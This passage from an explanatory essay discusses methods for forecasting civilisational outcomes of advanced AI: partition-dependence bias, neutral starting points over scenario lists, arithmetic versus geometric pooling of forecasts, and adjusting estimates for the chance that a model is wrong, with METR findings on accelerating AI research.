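Multiplying the averages gives too low an answer because most societies that reach a second attempt have come through mild collapses. Beard and colleagues found that nobody had yet used Bayesian networks to study existential risk directly.

Like the tournament, prediction markets can't reward correct forecasts of extinction, but they could price events that might cause a delay or come close to a disaster, such as a terrorist group detonating a nuclear weapon.

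Partial success is the hardest class to estimate with these methods, because they measure the likelihood of hazards, not the quality of a surviving civilisation. Experts could discuss how likely a permanent tyranny is, but how good or bad it would be is partly an ethical question. In the example, partial success has more than half of the final probability, and the value assigned to it affects the result more than any other input tested.

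### How the list of outcomes changes the answers

Even a well-informed expert's probability estimates depend on how the question divides the possibilities. People tend to start by giving every listed outcome an equal probability and then adjust too little. Psychologists call this bias partition dependence.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, tested this on 603 Americans by asking the same question in two ways. Half estimated the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week, wording that suggests two possibilities, and their median answer was 24 percent. The other half estimated the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, wording that suggests seven, and their median was 15 percent, close to one in seven. In a question about a job applicant, wording that suggested ten possibilities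 instead of two lowered the median from 70 to 50 percent.

Ding and Feldman repeated experiments from 2003 and mostly found smaller effects. The wording did not clearly affect which of two bets people chose, or their estimates in a question about business. So the bias is real but varies from question to question.

*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) reports five studies of the bias toward giving every listed outcome the same probability. People who knew more about a subject showed less of the bias, though even leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that giving a range instead of a single number doesn't remove it. Since nobody knows much about how a civilisation with advanced AI would turn out, forecasts of the four classes may be especially vulnerable.

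*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models judgements as a mixture of what a person believes and an equal division. A simple version is

answer = (1 − w) × belief + w × n / k

where k is the number of outcomes on the list, n is how many of them count as the event, and w is the strength of the pull towards equal shares. Suppose the forecaster's real belief in extinction is 15 percent and w is 0.3. With the four classes on the list, the answer is 18 percent. If the question is simply "extinction or not", it is about 26 percent. If the list divides extinction into five causes and leaves the other three classes whole, it is 29 percent.

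Asking the question in two ways can help correct the bias. The answers of 18 and 29 percent differ by about 11 points, and the equal shares behind them (1/4 and 5/8) differ by 37.5 points. Dividing 11 by 37.5 gives w ≈ 0.3, and the formula then returns the original 15 percent. This assumes that the pull toward equal shares is as strong for one list as for the other. The example's own inputs may be biased too, since three of the four first-attempt probabilities are within ten points of 25 percent.

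Counting scenarios can give very different starting probabilities depending on which scenarios are listed. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of ten steps to estimate a 0.4 percent chance that by 2043 AI would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. In an appendix, they argue that this estimate is less extreme than it may seem. They list 22 scenarios, only 2 of which contain transformative AI, and suggest 2/22, or 9 percent, as a possible neutral starting point. They also admit that a list with 20 transformative scenarios and 2 others would make it 91 percent.

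Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare the future to a 20-sided die with unknown weights, where 5 percent is a more sensible first guess for any face than 50 percent. But scenarios are not alike in the way the faces of a die are. If someone split each of the two successes into ten scenarios, one for each company that might achieve it first, 20 of the 40 scenarios would be transformative, and the neutral starting point would be 50 percent even though nothing about AI had changed.

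Events have since gone against part of their argument. They thought early AI was unlikely to speed up technological progress greatly, partly because research was limited more by money than by intelligence. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported on the AI company Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

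*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that publicly available models are also improving quickly at work relevant to AI research. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. In its original results that length doubled every four months, and some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models still do worse where success is hard to check. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

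These results don't settle the 2043 forecast, which also depends on whether robots are cheap and there are enough chips, but they remove one of its main reasons for expecting slow progress. In a forum discussion, Sanders also agreed with a critic that the paper had assigned no explicit probability to some scenarios, and that including them would produce much higher numbers.

### Averaging forecasters who disagree

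Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 1 percent chance and another gives it 50 percent. Their mean is 25.5 percent. Another method is to average the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The two forecasters' odds are 1/99 and 1. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so the pooled odds are

√(1/99 × 1) ≈ 0.1005

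which is a probability of 0.1005 / 1.1005, or about 9.1 percent. The choice of method changes the answer by a factor of almost three.

The arithmetic mean is right if one of the two forecasters has the correct model and we think each is equally likely to be the one who does. There is then an even chance that the risk is 1 percent or 50 percent, so the overall risk is 25.5 percent. The geometric mean makes more sense if both are making noisy guesses from the same evidence and their errors tend to be a multiple of the true risk rather than a number of percentage points.

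Sanders objects that with the geometric mean, a single answer of 0 percent makes the pooled answer 0 percent, whatever everyone else thinks. An answer just above zero can also lower the pooled answer sharply. If nine people say 10 percent and the tenth says one in a billion, the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7 percent, while the arithmetic mean gives 9 percent. The arithmetic mean, however, can be raised sharply by a single high answer. If nine people say 0.1 percent and the tenth says 99 percent, it gives 10 percent.

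With four classes, there is another complication. In this example, the two forecasters agree about delay and disagree about everything else.

| | Full success | Partial success | Delay | Extinction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 40% | 39% | 20% | 1% | 100% |
| Second forecaster | 10% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Mean | 25% | 29.5% | 20% | 25.5% | 100% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 21% | 29% | 20% | 9% | 79% |
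| The same, rescaled | 27% | 36% | 25% | 12% | 100% |

Pooling the odds for each class separately leaves 21 percent of the probability unassigned. Rescaling the results to total 100 percent raises delay to 25 percent, although both forecasters gave it 20. The mean avoids both problems and is the safer choice for a complete table, as long as someone checks whether one or two extreme answers have skewed it.

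Pooling final results is also better than pooling inputs. Suppose one forecaster gives delay a 40 percent chance, with a 10 percent chance of full success afterwards, and another gives delay a 10 percent chance, with a 40 percent chance of full success afterwards. Both give full success after a delay a 4 percent chance. Averaging their inputs and then multiplying gives 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6 percent, which neither of them believes. Beard and colleagues warn of the same problem when researchers multiply the medians of separate survey questions.

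A pooled forecast should sometimes be more confident than the individual forecasts in it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders borrow an example from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which a president's advisers all give a raid a 70 percent chance of success. If they have all read the same report, the pooled forecast should also be 70 percent. But if two advisers started from even odds and each reached 70 percent from separate evidence, the combined odds are (7/3)² to 1, a probability of 84 percent. Tetlock found that raising the confidence of pooled forecasts in this way made them more accurate in a tournament. The adjustment is harder to justify for extinction, since most people who forecast extinction have read the same arguments.

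### When the model itself is wrong

A calculation gives the probability of an event only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, correct for this with the formula

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance if it did, the true estimate is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

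Flaws that serious are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. One safety argument for a particle collider in New York used about 30 steps to show that the yearly risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 percent chance of at least one error. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed that the argument ignored a selection effect, because only people on surviving planets can observe that their planet has survived. The estimated risk was still tiny after this flaw was corrected, but nobody had known beforehand that it would be.

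Ord and colleagues apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that their method is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should be kept, the combined estimate is about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

One might object that this reasoning would forbid almost everything, since any action has some tiny chance of ending the world. Ord and colleagues reply that dropping a pencil is no more likely to end the world than not dropping it, so the risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the objection hardly applies to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

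For the same reason, a small chance of error makes little difference to most of the four-class table. A one in a thousand chance of a flaw can't move the 20.8 percent for extinction by even a tenth of a point. But a model of civilisation's whole future is much more likely to be wrong than a physics calculation. Suppose it has a 40 percent chance of leaving out something important, and extinction would then have a 30 percent chance. The final figure becomes

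0.6 × 0.208 + 0.4 × 0.30 ≈ 0.245

If the chance of extinction when the model fails is instead 10 percent, the figure falls to about 16 percent. The correction always raises an extremely small estimate but can raise or lower a moderate one.

It also lowers estimates close to 100 percent, such as Rodriguez's figure of at least 97 percent for recovery. If her model has a 25 percent chance of being badly wrong, and people would then have only a 30 percent chance of rebuilding, the chance of recovery is

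0.75 × 0.97 + 0.25 × 0.30 ≈ 0.80

That is the 16 points out of 20 in the worked example.

A second, independent argument would reduce the allowance for error. If another model also gave 97 percent and had its own 25 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that both were wrong would be about 6 percent. The estimate for recovery would rise to about 93 percent, and the value of a delay would rise from 0.215 to about 0.24. But a second model based on the same history of farming and industry would probably have the same errors as the first, so it would justify a much smaller increase.
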